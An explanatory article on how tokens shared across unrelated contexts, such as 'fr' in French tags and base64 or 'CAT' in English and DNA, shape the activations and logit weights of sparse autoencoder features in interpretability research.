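# How Tokens Shared Across Contexts Affect the Interpretation of Language Models

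## Why does the same token appear in unrelated kinds of text?

The string "fr" is a token, one entry in the fixed vocabulary of units in which a language model reads and writes text. The model receives this same token in two unrelated kinds of text. Web pages use "fr" as an abbreviation for French, for instance in the tag that declares a page's language. It also appears in base64, a scheme for writing images, keys and other binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. There the two letters stand for twelve bits of data. Because base64 has an alphabet of 64 characters, an "f" followed by an "r" occurs by chance about once in every 4,096 positions in random data.

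A shared token is one that occurs fairly often in two or more unrelated kinds of text, and its context is the kind of text it appears in. Shared tokens matter to interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers look for internal signals that each track one thing, such as the presence of base64, and a shared token alone is not enough to identify the context. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses "fr" to explain why one such signal raises the model's scores for some base64 tokens less than for others.

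### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A vocabulary of whole words cannot represent words it lacks, and a vocabulary of single letters turns texts into very long sequences. To address both problems, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. BPE starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair, and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

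Their paper includes a short program with a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word. At the start, the pair "e s" occurs 6 + 3 = 9 times, in "newest" and "widest". The pairs "s t" and "t ·" also occur nine times, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it counted first.

| Merge | Pair and count | New unit | The four words afterwards |
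|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s, 9 | es | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w es t ·, w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t, 9 | est | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est ·, w i d est · |
| 3 | est + ·, 9 | est· | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o, 7 | lo | lo w ·, lo w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |

To tokenise new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. "Forest" becomes f, o, r, est·, and the French verb "est", meaning "is", becomes the single unit est·. The algorithm formed that unit because two English superlatives were common in its corpus. Since the procedure doesn't take meaning into account, it uses the same unit for the French verb and the end of the English noun.

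The tokenisers of current models differ in a few details. In the usual version, described in *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the tokeniser first splits the text into words, and merges cannot cross word boundaries. It then breaks each word into bytes, which have 256 possible values, instead of characters. Many tokenisers also attach a preceding space to a word rather than marking its end, so "est" after a space and "est" at the end of "forest" get separate entries. This separates some uses of the same string, but not uses that both follow a space.

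Hayase and colleagues also wrote down the rule that decides each merge. Suppose the training text mixes several categories, such as English, German and Python code. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be their shares of the mix, and let c₁(p), c₂(p) and so on be how often the pair p occurs in equal-sized samples of each. The next merge is the pair with the largest total

α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + α₃c₃(p) + …

Merges are chosen by a pair's total count across all categories of text, so a pair can be merged because it is frequent in just one of them. The 52nd merge in the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break, which reflects how much code its training text contained. The same merge then applies to a semicolon at the end of a line of verse. Hayase and colleagues used the order of merges to estimate the mix of text that tokenisers learned from. They estimated that the text was 99% English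 for GPT-2's tokeniser and about 63% code for GPT-3.5's.

Text can contain a token's letters without producing that token, because the tokeniser can merge them into a longer one. For example, "from" does not produce the token "fr" if the vocabulary has an entry for the whole word. The token "fr" appears where no longer token fits, which happens often in base64. This mechanism is still in use. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists OpenAI's o200k_base and the tokenisers of Llama 3 and Mistral among the byte-level BPE systems in production.

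### Kinds of shared token

| Kind | Token | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation that is also encoded data | fr | "French"; base64 |
| Word that is also a sequence | CAT | the animal, in capitals; the DNA bases cytosine, adenine, thymine |
| Word spelled alike in two languages | die | German "the"; English "stop living", or one of a pair of dice |
| Fragment of many words | or | "poor"; "error" |
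| Byte found in several scripts | E0 | Devanagari, Tamil and Thai letters |

Base64 and DNA sequences have no words. Each is a string of characters from a small alphabet, so any token spelled entirely from that alphabet can appear in it. For base64, that includes every token made of unaccented English letters, as Bricken and colleagues point out. DNA has only four letters, so only a handful of English words, such as CAT, TAG and ACT, can appear in it.

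The overlap is much larger between languages. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists 2,806 cognates, which Dutch and English share in both form and meaning, and 511 "false friends", which they share in form only. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) compared the tokens of word pairs across five multilingual models and found 18 times as much overlap for both cognates and false friends as for non-cognates.

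Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found in *False Friends Are Not Foes* that large English and German corpora had 75,922 token types in common, 83% of all the types that occurred in either. This overstates how many tokens are shared in the sense used here, because a single stray English word in a German text is enough to count. (Their tokeniser also did not use BPE.) Their figures weighted by frequency are more informative. They ranked about 41,000 of the common types by how similarly the two languages used them. The less similar half made up 76% of the running English text and 68% of the German, while the more similar half made up about a fifth of each. "Less similar" is relative here and does not mean that the uses are unrelated.

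Fragments such as "or" are shared because many words end in the same short string. The pair in the table comes from an experiment in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). Llama 2 7B normally reads "poor" and "error" as single tokens, but Busigin and Pinter forced it to read "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" to watch its early layers combine the fragments into words. In ordinary text, words too rare to have their own token are also split into fragments.

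Computers store most text in UTF-8, which gives each character between one and four bytes. According to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), unaccented English letters and many Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic and Hebrew characters take one or two, while Chinese, Devanagari, Tamil and Thai characters take three. Programmers write each byte as two hexadecimal digits. The Devanagari letter न is E0 A4 A8, the Tamil letter ண is E0 AE A3, and Thai letters begin with E0 B8, so all three scripts share the byte E0. Later bytes repeat too. A3 is the last byte of both the Tamil letter ண and the Arabic letter أ, which is D8 A3.

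If the tokeniser's training text contains enough of a script, merges join these bytes into whole characters, and the sharing is no longer visible in the tokens. If it contains too little, every character is split into separate bytes. With an amount in between, the vocabulary includes many partial characters. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives the example of a token made of a space and the byte D0, which is used in the merges for many Cyrillic letters. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) reports that bytes from E4 to ED are far more frequent than others in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, because so many characters in these languages begin with them.

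*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) proposes replacing the bytes with two units per character, one for its script block and one for its position within that block. The first unit then identifies the script, but characters at the same position in different blocks still share the second.

In all of these cases, one token has several uses. The literature on tokenisation often uses "ambiguity" for the converse, where one text has several possible token sequences. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokeniser might always split into "sam" and "pler" although "sa", "mp" and "ler" spell the same word.

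### Shared tokens and polysemantic neurons

The ambiguity of tokens is easy to confuse with a separate ambiguity in a network's neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a network that outputs a number, called its activation, for a given input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. These kinds of text have few tokens in common, so shared tokens can hardly be the cause.

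A toy calculation in the same paper shows how such neurons can arise without any shared tokens. The model has one neuron that is either on or off, and it reads four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both A and B.

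The tokeniser and the text determine whether a token is shared, so anyone can check this without examining the model. Whether a neuron is polysemantic, however, depends on what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their model that differed only in the random numbers they started from. The token "Fr" was equally shared in both because they used the same vocabulary and text, but the neurons matched poorly, with a median correlation of 0.46 between a neuron and its closest counterpart in the other copy.

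### Sparse autoencoders and the 2023 model

The study's model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with only one layer. It represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons processes it. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

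Bricken and colleagues suspected that the 512 neurons carried many more than 512 signals, each spread over many neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. To pull the signals apart they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' activations as a sum of a few active parts. Let x be the list of 512 activations at one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list f:

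f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from f:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the space of 512 activations, with length one. Such a direction is a feature, and the number f in front of it is the feature activation, which says how strongly the feature is present at that token. Training minimises

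‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

averaged over the data. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term charges for activation, at a price λ that the researchers choose, and so pushes most feature activations to exactly zero. Nothing in this objective mentions tokens, contexts or the model's predictions. A feature that fires only in base64 has to emerge from patterns in the activations alone.

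The team trained many autoencoders on about eight billion activation vectors and analysed one, called A/1, most closely. It has 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Its base64 feature, the one behind the remark about "fr", is number 2,357, or A/1/2357. Of the 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. When the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, so the features are an incomplete account even of this small network.

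To see what a feature does, researchers look at the model's output. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns these logits into the probability that each token comes next. Researchers test a feature's effect by ablating it, which means removing it. They subtract the feature's activation times its direction d from x, run the rest of the model, and record how the probability of the token that actually follows has changed.

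In a one-layer model, little happens after the MLP. Its output passes through one matrix back to 128 numbers, then through a normalising step, then through another matrix that produces the logits. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so without the normalising step, doubling a feature's activation would double what it adds to each logit. The normalising step makes the effect only nearly linear, because it rescales the vector by an amount that depends on everything else in it. For each feature and each token, a single number called the logit weight gives the direct effect of one unit of activation on that token's logit. The probabilities do not double when the activation does, because turning logits into probabilities involves exponentials.

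This shortcut doesn't work in a deeper model, because later layers transform a feature's output in ways that depend on the rest of the text. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the same linearity makes their findings less certain to apply to deeper models, though they were somewhat reassured that other groups had already found interpretable features in models with several layers.

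## Why does a feature respond to shared tokens by degrees?

A larger feature activation always means more of the feature's direction, as *PhysSAE* (2026) notes for sparse autoencoders in physics networks, but the size of the activation can represent different things in different features. It may represent an amount in some features, such as how formal a text is, and in a feature that tracks a context, it may represent how probable that context is given the text so far.

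Under the evidence account of graded activation, a feature's activation follows the probability that its concept is present, so a shared token should partly activate the feature. "CAT" makes DNA more likely but could still mean the animal, so a DNA feature should respond to it more than to "dog" and less than to a long run of bases.

Tracking such probabilities improves prediction. Let p be the probability that the current text is DNA. The best prediction for a next token t is then a weighted average over the two kinds of text:

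P(t) = p × P(t in DNA) + (1 − p) × P(t in other text)

A model that always treated "CAT" as DNA, or never did, would use the wrong weights and predict worse on average.

### The evidence in CAT and GAT

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that at the start of a text the odds of DNA are 1 to 10,000. In DNA, "CAT" has a probability of 1/64, since each of its three letters is one of four bases. In other text its probability is 1/100,000. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of these two probabilities:

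1/10,000 × (1/64 ÷ 1/100,000) = 1/10,000 × 1,562.5 ≈ 0.156

Odds of 0.156 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.156/1.156, or 13.5%. The next token, "GAT", has a probability of 1/64 in DNA and 1/1,000,000 elsewhere, so it multiplies the odds by another 15,625.

| Text so far | Odds of DNA | Probability | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | −9.2 |
| CAT | 0.156 to 1 | 13.5% | −1.9 |
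| CAT GAT | 2,441 to 1 | 99.96% | 7.8 |

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that tokens are independent of each other within each kind of text, which is roughly true of DNA but not of English. The calculation also ignores that real tokenisers cut DNA into pieces of varying length. Even without these simplifications, one ambiguous token would leave real doubt about which kind of text it is, and a second would remove nearly all of that doubt.

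Even at the doubtful stage, when p is 13.5%, the weighted average puts the probability of "GAT" at about 1 in 470, up from one in a million.

The starting odds matter as much as the token. Biologists often write "5'-" in front of a DNA sequence to mark which end comes first. If that prefix had already brought the odds to 1 to 10, "CAT" would raise them to 156 to 1, or 99.4%. A feature should therefore respond more strongly to the same token in some contexts than in others.

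A feature could follow the probability or the logarithm of the odds, and these behave differently. The probability levels off near 100%, while the logarithm keeps growing with each new piece of evidence. In a one-layer model there is a reason to expect the logarithm. Take a token g that is common in DNA and almost absent elsewhere, and a token w for which the reverse holds. The weighted average then gives

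P(g)/P(w) ≈ p/(1 − p) × P(g in DNA)/P(w in other text)

The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit of g minus the logit of w should equal the log odds of DNA plus a constant. A feature adds to the logits nearly in proportion to its activation, so an activation that rises linearly with the log odds would produce the right predictions from fixed logit weights. This derivation describes an ideal predictor, and a trained model may do something cruder.

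Activations can't be negative, though, and the encoder's offset acts as a threshold. If the threshold is at even odds, a feature that followed the logarithm exactly would not activate on "CAT" and would activate at 7.8 on "GAT". If the threshold is at −5, its activations would be 3.1 and 12.8. The evidence account therefore allows either no activation or a weak one on an ambiguous token, so a single token can't refute it.

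### The DNA and Arabic features

The 2023 model has a DNA feature, A/1/2937, which responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Bricken and colleagues observed that it may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, but that by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. In one of their random examples, the feature was inactive on a token where the text was already DNA, then began to fire on the next token. All ten random examples in which it fired strongly, with an activation above 6, were DNA.

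The evidence account, with a high threshold, predicts that the feature's activation will stay at zero and then jump. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern if the feature just needs two or three DNA-like tokens in a row, regardless of how ambiguous each one is. A researcher could test between these explanations by starting a sequence with a single long token that almost never occurs outside DNA. The feature should activate on that token if the evidence account is right, but only after one or two more DNA-like tokens if it is just counting.

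In the string "5'-TCT", the feature fires on the characters "'-", before any base has appeared, which suggests that it does more than count bases. When Bricken and colleagues turned the feature off, the model predicted the bases that followed less well. The prefix is not DNA, but it is good evidence that DNA comes next, and predicting the next token depends on that probability.

The figures for the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, are more precise. This feature responds to text in Arabic script, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues measured the share of tokens in that script for each range of activation. The last column of the table, calculated from their measurements, shows how many times higher the odds of Arabic script are in each range than for a random training token.

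| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

A token that activates the feature even weakly is far more likely to be in Arabic script than a random token. Three out of four such tokens are still not in Arabic script, because it is so rare in the training text. The share that are in Arabic script rises with activation strength. This is consistent with strength reflecting confidence, but any noisy detector would show the same rise if its noise were usually smaller than its signal.

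Shared tokens do not explain the weak activations in this table well. Arabic letters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and they seldom appear in unrelated text. The tokeniser splits many of them into two bytes, and the second byte also occurs in other scripts. But the first byte is often D8 or D9, which points to Arabic, and the feature typically fires only on the last byte, when there is little doubt about the script. The evidence account therefore predicts a strong activation. It does not explain why the feature would fire weakly on text in other scripts, except where Arabic is likely to follow.

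The second copy of the model, trained on the same text, also has an Arabic feature, B/1/1334. Its activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's feature, but Bricken and colleagues found B/1/1334 more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. The text was equally ambiguous for both models, so the extra weak activations in the first model's feature must come from a difference between the two training runs, either in the model or in its autoencoder.

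### Other sources of weak activation

Weak activations are generally harder to interpret, not only for the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score how well interpretations fitted the data, without knowing which examples came from features and which from neurons. To avoid judging by the strongest examples alone, they divided each range of activation into 11 equal intervals and scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median interval for a feature scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

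They suggested that a learned feature might lie at a slight angle to the ideal one. A calculation shows why this would mostly affect weak activations. Suppose the model has one direction for Arabic script and a perpendicular one for Cyrillic, and the autoencoder's Arabic direction tilts 10 degrees towards the Cyrillic one. Arabic text with a strength of 10 then registers as 10 × cos 10°, or 9.8, which is almost right. Cyrillic text with a strength of 10 registers as 10 × sin 10°, or 1.7, when it should register as zero. The encoder's offset can remove some of this error, but it also removes faint signals that really are Arabic. If this explanation is right, the weak activations are measurement errors, and a better autoencoder would have fewer of them. The Hebrew feature in the same model is consistent with a tilt, since it fires weakly on other languages with non-Latin scripts.

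Another possibility is that the feature responds to several things, one of which dominates at high strength. Bricken and colleagues conceded that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a clear case in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. They ranked one feature's activations by strength and divided them into ten equal groups. In the seven strongest groups, the feature fired inside the documentation strings of Python code. In the three weakest, it fired in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code, so an annotator who saw only the strongest examples would have wrongly concluded that it responded only to code.

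A correct activation can also look like a false alarm because the proxy misses a genuine case. A proxy is a score that researchers compute from the text alone to decide whether a context is present. The DNA proxy, for example, misses "TGG AGT" because of the space. Strong activations can be misjudged in the same way as weak ones. The Hebrew proxy doesn't count spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text as Hebrew, because those characters belong to other Unicode blocks, but some of the Hebrew feature's strong activations fall on them.

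Splitting words into fragments might weaken a feature's activation even when the context is clear. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the more heavily a tokeniser splits words, the weaker the connections between features in a model's multilingual circuits, with a correlation of −0.82. The paper attributes this to the early layers having to reassemble words before they can process meaning, which weakens the initial activations. Arabic is one of the affected languages, though by the middle layers it has the same shared representations as the others. The correlation does not establish that splitting is the cause. If it is, some weak activations in Arabic text occur because the model is still reassembling words, not because it is uncertain about the script.

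How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. An activation of 0.5 adds about a tenth as much to each logit as an activation of 5, so weak false positives have little effect on the one-layer model's predictions. Weighted by strength, most of the Arabic feature's activation falls on Arabic script. But if someone uses the feature to detect Arabic script and counts any activation above zero, only 81% of the detections are correct.

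### Telling the explanations apart

Only the evidence account predicts that the same token should activate the feature more strongly as the preceding text raises the odds that the sequence is DNA. A researcher could test this by comparing activations on "CAT" after a sentence about pets, at the start of a file, after "5'-" and after fifty bases. A tilted direction wouldn't explain this order. It predicts weak activations on whatever kind of text the direction tilts towards, and these should change when the researcher retrains the autoencoder. Under the evidence account, weak activations on ambiguous tokens should remain after retraining, because the text itself is ambiguous.

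Parts of this experiment have already been done. In October 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a feature for eyes that fires on the eyes in smiley faces drawn with text characters, as well as on prose about eyes in several languages. It doesn't fire on an "@" alone, only on one that follows lines establishing that the text is a drawing. In SVG, a code for vector graphics, it fires on an eye only after a circle has outlined the face. So the preceding text can determine whether a feature responds to a shared token. But these examples compare clear context with none, and a test of the evidence account needs cases in between, where the context leaves room for doubt.

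In a deeper model, the result also depends on the layer. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) found a feature in BERT, an earlier 12-layer language model, for the word "left" in the sense of departing. At layer 0, the feature activated most strongly on instances of "left" in different senses. By layer 2, most of the wrong senses had dropped out of the top examples, and by layer 4 all of them had. Measuring the feature only at layer 0, before the model has taken in much context, would wrongly suggest that context does not affect it.

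### Forcing features to be on or off

If graded activations carry useful information, removing the grades should do damage. Quirke and colleagues removed them to make features easier to interpret. They suspected that the exact strength of each feature in a sparse autoencoder contains hidden, uninterpretable information, so they built versions in which every activation is either 0 or 1.

Their networks keep only the k highest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. The binary version then replaces every remaining positive value with 1. Most experiments used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. The team trained binary and continuous versions on 10 billion tokens each. For most settings on SmolLM2-135M, they repeated the training from three random initializations.

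To score interpretability, they gave another language model, Llama 3.1, 40 examples of text that activated a feature, drawn from all ten strength groups, and had it write an explanation of the feature. Llama then used the explanation to separate 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. In the stricter version of the task, called fuzzing, it classified highlighted tokens by whether they activated the feature. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1.

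When every feature counted equally, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every k tested. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the activations less well, and replacing the original activations with their reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions more. They also had more features that fired extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, with no discernible pattern, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

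These few features barely affect a plain average over features, but they strongly affect an average weighted by how often each feature fires. With that weighting, the binary coders' advantage disappeared, and the continuous versions did slightly better. Quirke and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suspect that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into the frequent features, bringing polysemanticity with it.

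A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B went the other way. There the binary transcoder stayed ahead even with weighting:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features counted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, features counted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

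Detection is the easier task of deciding whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. One run is weaker evidence than repeated runs on the smaller model, but it leaves open whether larger models also lose the advantage. Some features also score higher than they should. A binary feature for words about searching had perfect scores, although it failed to fire on several uses of those words. The test was unlikely to catch these misses because its random passages rarely contained the word "search".

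The experiment bears only indirectly on shared tokens. A binary DNA feature cannot distinguish the 13.5% after "CAT" from the 99.96% after "CAT GAT". A binary coder could keep the distinction only by using more features, such as one for possible DNA and another for near-certain DNA. The poorer reconstruction fits the view that a feature's strength carries information, but the experiment did not separate whether that information might concern confidence, amount or a mixture of meanings. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the extra prediction error is concentrated on ambiguous tokens, such as the opening tokens of DNA sequences. Quirke and colleagues expect that some concepts suit continuous values and others binary ones, and propose networks with both.

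### Activation strength as a measure of confidence

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, came closer to treating activation strength as confidence. They recorded how strongly neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 responded to text labelled by concept, such as news stories sorted by subject. Many of these units responded to several concepts. The ranges of activation for different concepts overlapped completely in some units, and partly or hardly at all in others.

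A separability score between 0 and 1 summarises the overlap, with higher values meaning that a unit's activations differ more clearly between concepts. On the news stories, Gemma's neurons averaged 0.37, the features of a smaller autoencoder 0.65 and those of a larger one 0.71. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of emotions, from 0.32 for the neurons to 0.43 and 0.45 for the two autoencoders. A unit that responds to only one concept automatically scores 1, so part of the autoencoders' advantage may come from features that don't activate on most concepts.

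From the same measurements they calculated how probable a concept is, given the activation x of a unit. If fᵢ(x) is how often concept i produces an activation near x, the probability of concept i is

fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x))

Fereidouni and colleagues removed a concept from a model by reducing activations most where they most clearly belonged to that concept. In 38 of 40 comparisons, the method removed the concept more selectively when applied to sparse autoencoder features than to the model's own neurons. The exact strength of a feature's activation therefore carries information about the concept that an on-or-off reading would discard.

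Even so, activation strength is not a measure of confidence, because the responses to each concept roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different concepts can have different centres. If sports stories activated a feature at around 2 and business stories at around 6, an activation of 2 would be good evidence of sport rather than weak evidence of business. The evidence account applies only to a feature with a single context, whose probability keeps rising with the activation. The Arabic feature comes close to this, unlike the Python feature in SmolLM2.

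The formula also assumes that all concepts are equally common, which is reasonable for a balanced dataset but badly wrong for rare contexts. The weakest activations of the Arabic feature multiply the odds of Arabic script by about 260. Applied to the script's real share of 0.13%, this factor gives the 25% probability that Bricken and colleagues measured, whereas even starting odds would give 99.6%.

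## Why does a model raise a shared token's probability by less?

An active feature raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to that token's logit weight. Bricken and colleagues plotted these weights across the vocabulary for several features. For the Arabic feature, nearly all tokens have weights around zero, but a small group has much higher weights. This group consists of Arabic characters and the bytes that help to spell them, especially D8 and D9.

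The base64 feature's weights also have a second group, of tokens highly specific to base64, but it overlaps with the main group. Tokens on the right-hand side of the main group tend to be neutral or slightly more common in base64, and the weights shift gradually from these to the highly specific tokens. The matching feature in the second copy of the model has the same overlap.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a token either belongs to Arabic script or doesn't, whereas tokens vary in how strongly they indicate base64. For example, they thought it sensible for the model "to be cautious in up-weighting fr", because the token's use in French may already give it a higher prior (its probability before the feature has any effect). They didn't test this explanation, and interference (small unwanted weights left over from superposition) could also blur the boundary between the groups of tokens.

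"Cautious" could mean that a common token needs a smaller boost to reach its correct probability in base64, or that a mistaken boost does more damage when the token is already likely.

### The ideal boost

A logit equals the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Suppose a model goes from knowing nothing about a text to being certain that it is base64. Apart from the constant, the logit of token t should then change by

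log [P(t in base64) / P(t)]

where P(t) is the token's frequency in text at large. This quantity is known as pointwise mutual information, which *PromptNCE* (2026) defines in the same form, as log P(y|x) − log P(y).

In random base64, any given two-character string has a probability of 1/4,096 and any three-character string 1/262,144. The general frequencies in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

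| Token | Probability in base64 | General frequency | Ratio | Ideal boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zF | 1/4,096 | 1/10,000,000 | 2,441 | 7.8 |
| fr | 1/4,096 | 1/100,000 | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| er | 1/4,096 | 1/2,000 | 0.49 | −0.7 |
| ing | 1/262,144 | 1/1,000 | 0.004 | −5.6 |

"fr" and "zF" should end up equally probable. Since "fr" starts out 100 times more common, its boost is smaller by ln 100, or 4.6. This difference requires no hedging, because it appears even in a model that is completely certain of the context. (The table ignores that a tokeniser would often absorb either string into a longer token.)

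The ratio also explains the shapes of the two plots. By Bayes' rule, it equals the share of the token's occurrences that fall in the context, divided by the context's share of all text:

P(t in context) / P(t) = P(context given t) / P(context)

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A token that occurs only in Arabic script therefore has an ideal boost of ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6, whether it is a common letter or a rare one. Tokens that never occur there should get no boost. Few tokens occur both in Arabic script and elsewhere, so the weights should form two groups.

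The share of a token's occurrences that are in base64 can take almost any value. If one token in 10,000 were base64, about 24% of the occurrences of "zF" would be in base64, but only 0.24% of the occurrences of "fr". The share also depends on length, because each extra letter divides a string's probability in base64 by 64. Almost any short string of letters can turn up in base64, but most longer ones are far more common elsewhere. The ideal boost therefore varies continuously across tokens.

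DNA also shares tokens with English, yet Bricken and colleagues found that its top tokens, such as AGT, form a group separate from the bulk. The ratio explains this. With the invented frequencies used earlier, the ideal boost is 7.4 for "CAT" and 9.7 for "GAT". "CAT" gets a smaller boost because it is also an English word, but the boost is still large because DNA has only 64 possible triplets, so each is common in DNA. The ideal boost for a shared token is small only if the token's frequency elsewhere is high compared with its frequency in the context.

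Punctuation is an extreme case. A full stop is common both in Arabic script and outside it, so its ideal boost is close to zero. But probabilities must sum to one, so when the Arabic feature raises the logits of Arabic tokens, a full stop whose logit stays the same becomes less likely. Bricken and colleagues saw this in one short Arabic passage, where switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. In their examples, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. The feature's weights for shared punctuation may be too low, or full stops may be rarer in Arabic text than in text at large, in which case lowering their probability is right on average.

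### Boosts under uncertainty

A model is often unsure of the context. If the chance of base64 is p, the ideal boost is

log [1 + p × (ratio − 1)]

where the ratio is the one in the table above. (This treats a token's general frequency as its frequency outside base64, which is close enough for a rare context.)

| Chance of base64 | Boost for zF | Boost for fr | Boost for er |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.02 | −0.001 |
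| 1% | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 1.2 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 3.2 | −0.7 |

Even a small probability that the text is base64 is enough to multiply the model's probability of "zF" several times, while leaving that of "fr" almost unchanged. The probability of "zF" doubles once the chance of base64 reaches about 1 in 2,400, but the probability of "fr" doubles only when that chance reaches about 1 in 23.

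One feature with fixed weights cannot reproduce this table, because a change in its activation multiplies all its effects by the same factor. Between certainty and a 10% chance, the boost for "zF" falls to 71% of its full value and the boost for "fr" to 38%. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't help, because it leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged. The gap between "zF" and "fr" shrinks only from 4.6 to 4.3, while the gap between "fr" and "er" shrinks from 3.9 to 1.3. If the activation falls enough to match the first gap, the ratio of "fr" to "er" probabilities is about 11 times too high. If it falls enough to match the second, the ratio of "zF" to "fr" probabilities is about 17 times too low.

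The underlying difficulty is that a model uncertain about the context should average probabilities, but its features add to logits. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) identified a related limit on whole models and proposed a network that computes several next-token distributions, one for each value of a hidden variable, then averages them. If the hidden variable were the context, this would be exactly the average that the model needs.

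Standard models have a single set of logits, but *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that even a model with two hidden dimensions can give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A model also has many features, and others can correct the base64 feature's errors. The table therefore limits what one feature can do alone, and a researcher who reads a single feature's weights sees only part of the model's response to "fr".

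### Theory linking directions to log-odds

Bricken and colleagues expected features to follow log-likelihoods because features act on the logits almost linearly. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made this more precise by proving that a model's final representation is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind the text. The proof assumes that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about those concepts. A 10% chance of base64 leaves an entropy of 0.33 nats, nearly half the maximum for a yes-or-no question, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where shared tokens cause the most doubt.

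*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar theorem. If a model's learned log-odds for a concept are the same in every context, the model must represent that concept linearly. The paper concedes that this assumption may be restrictive.

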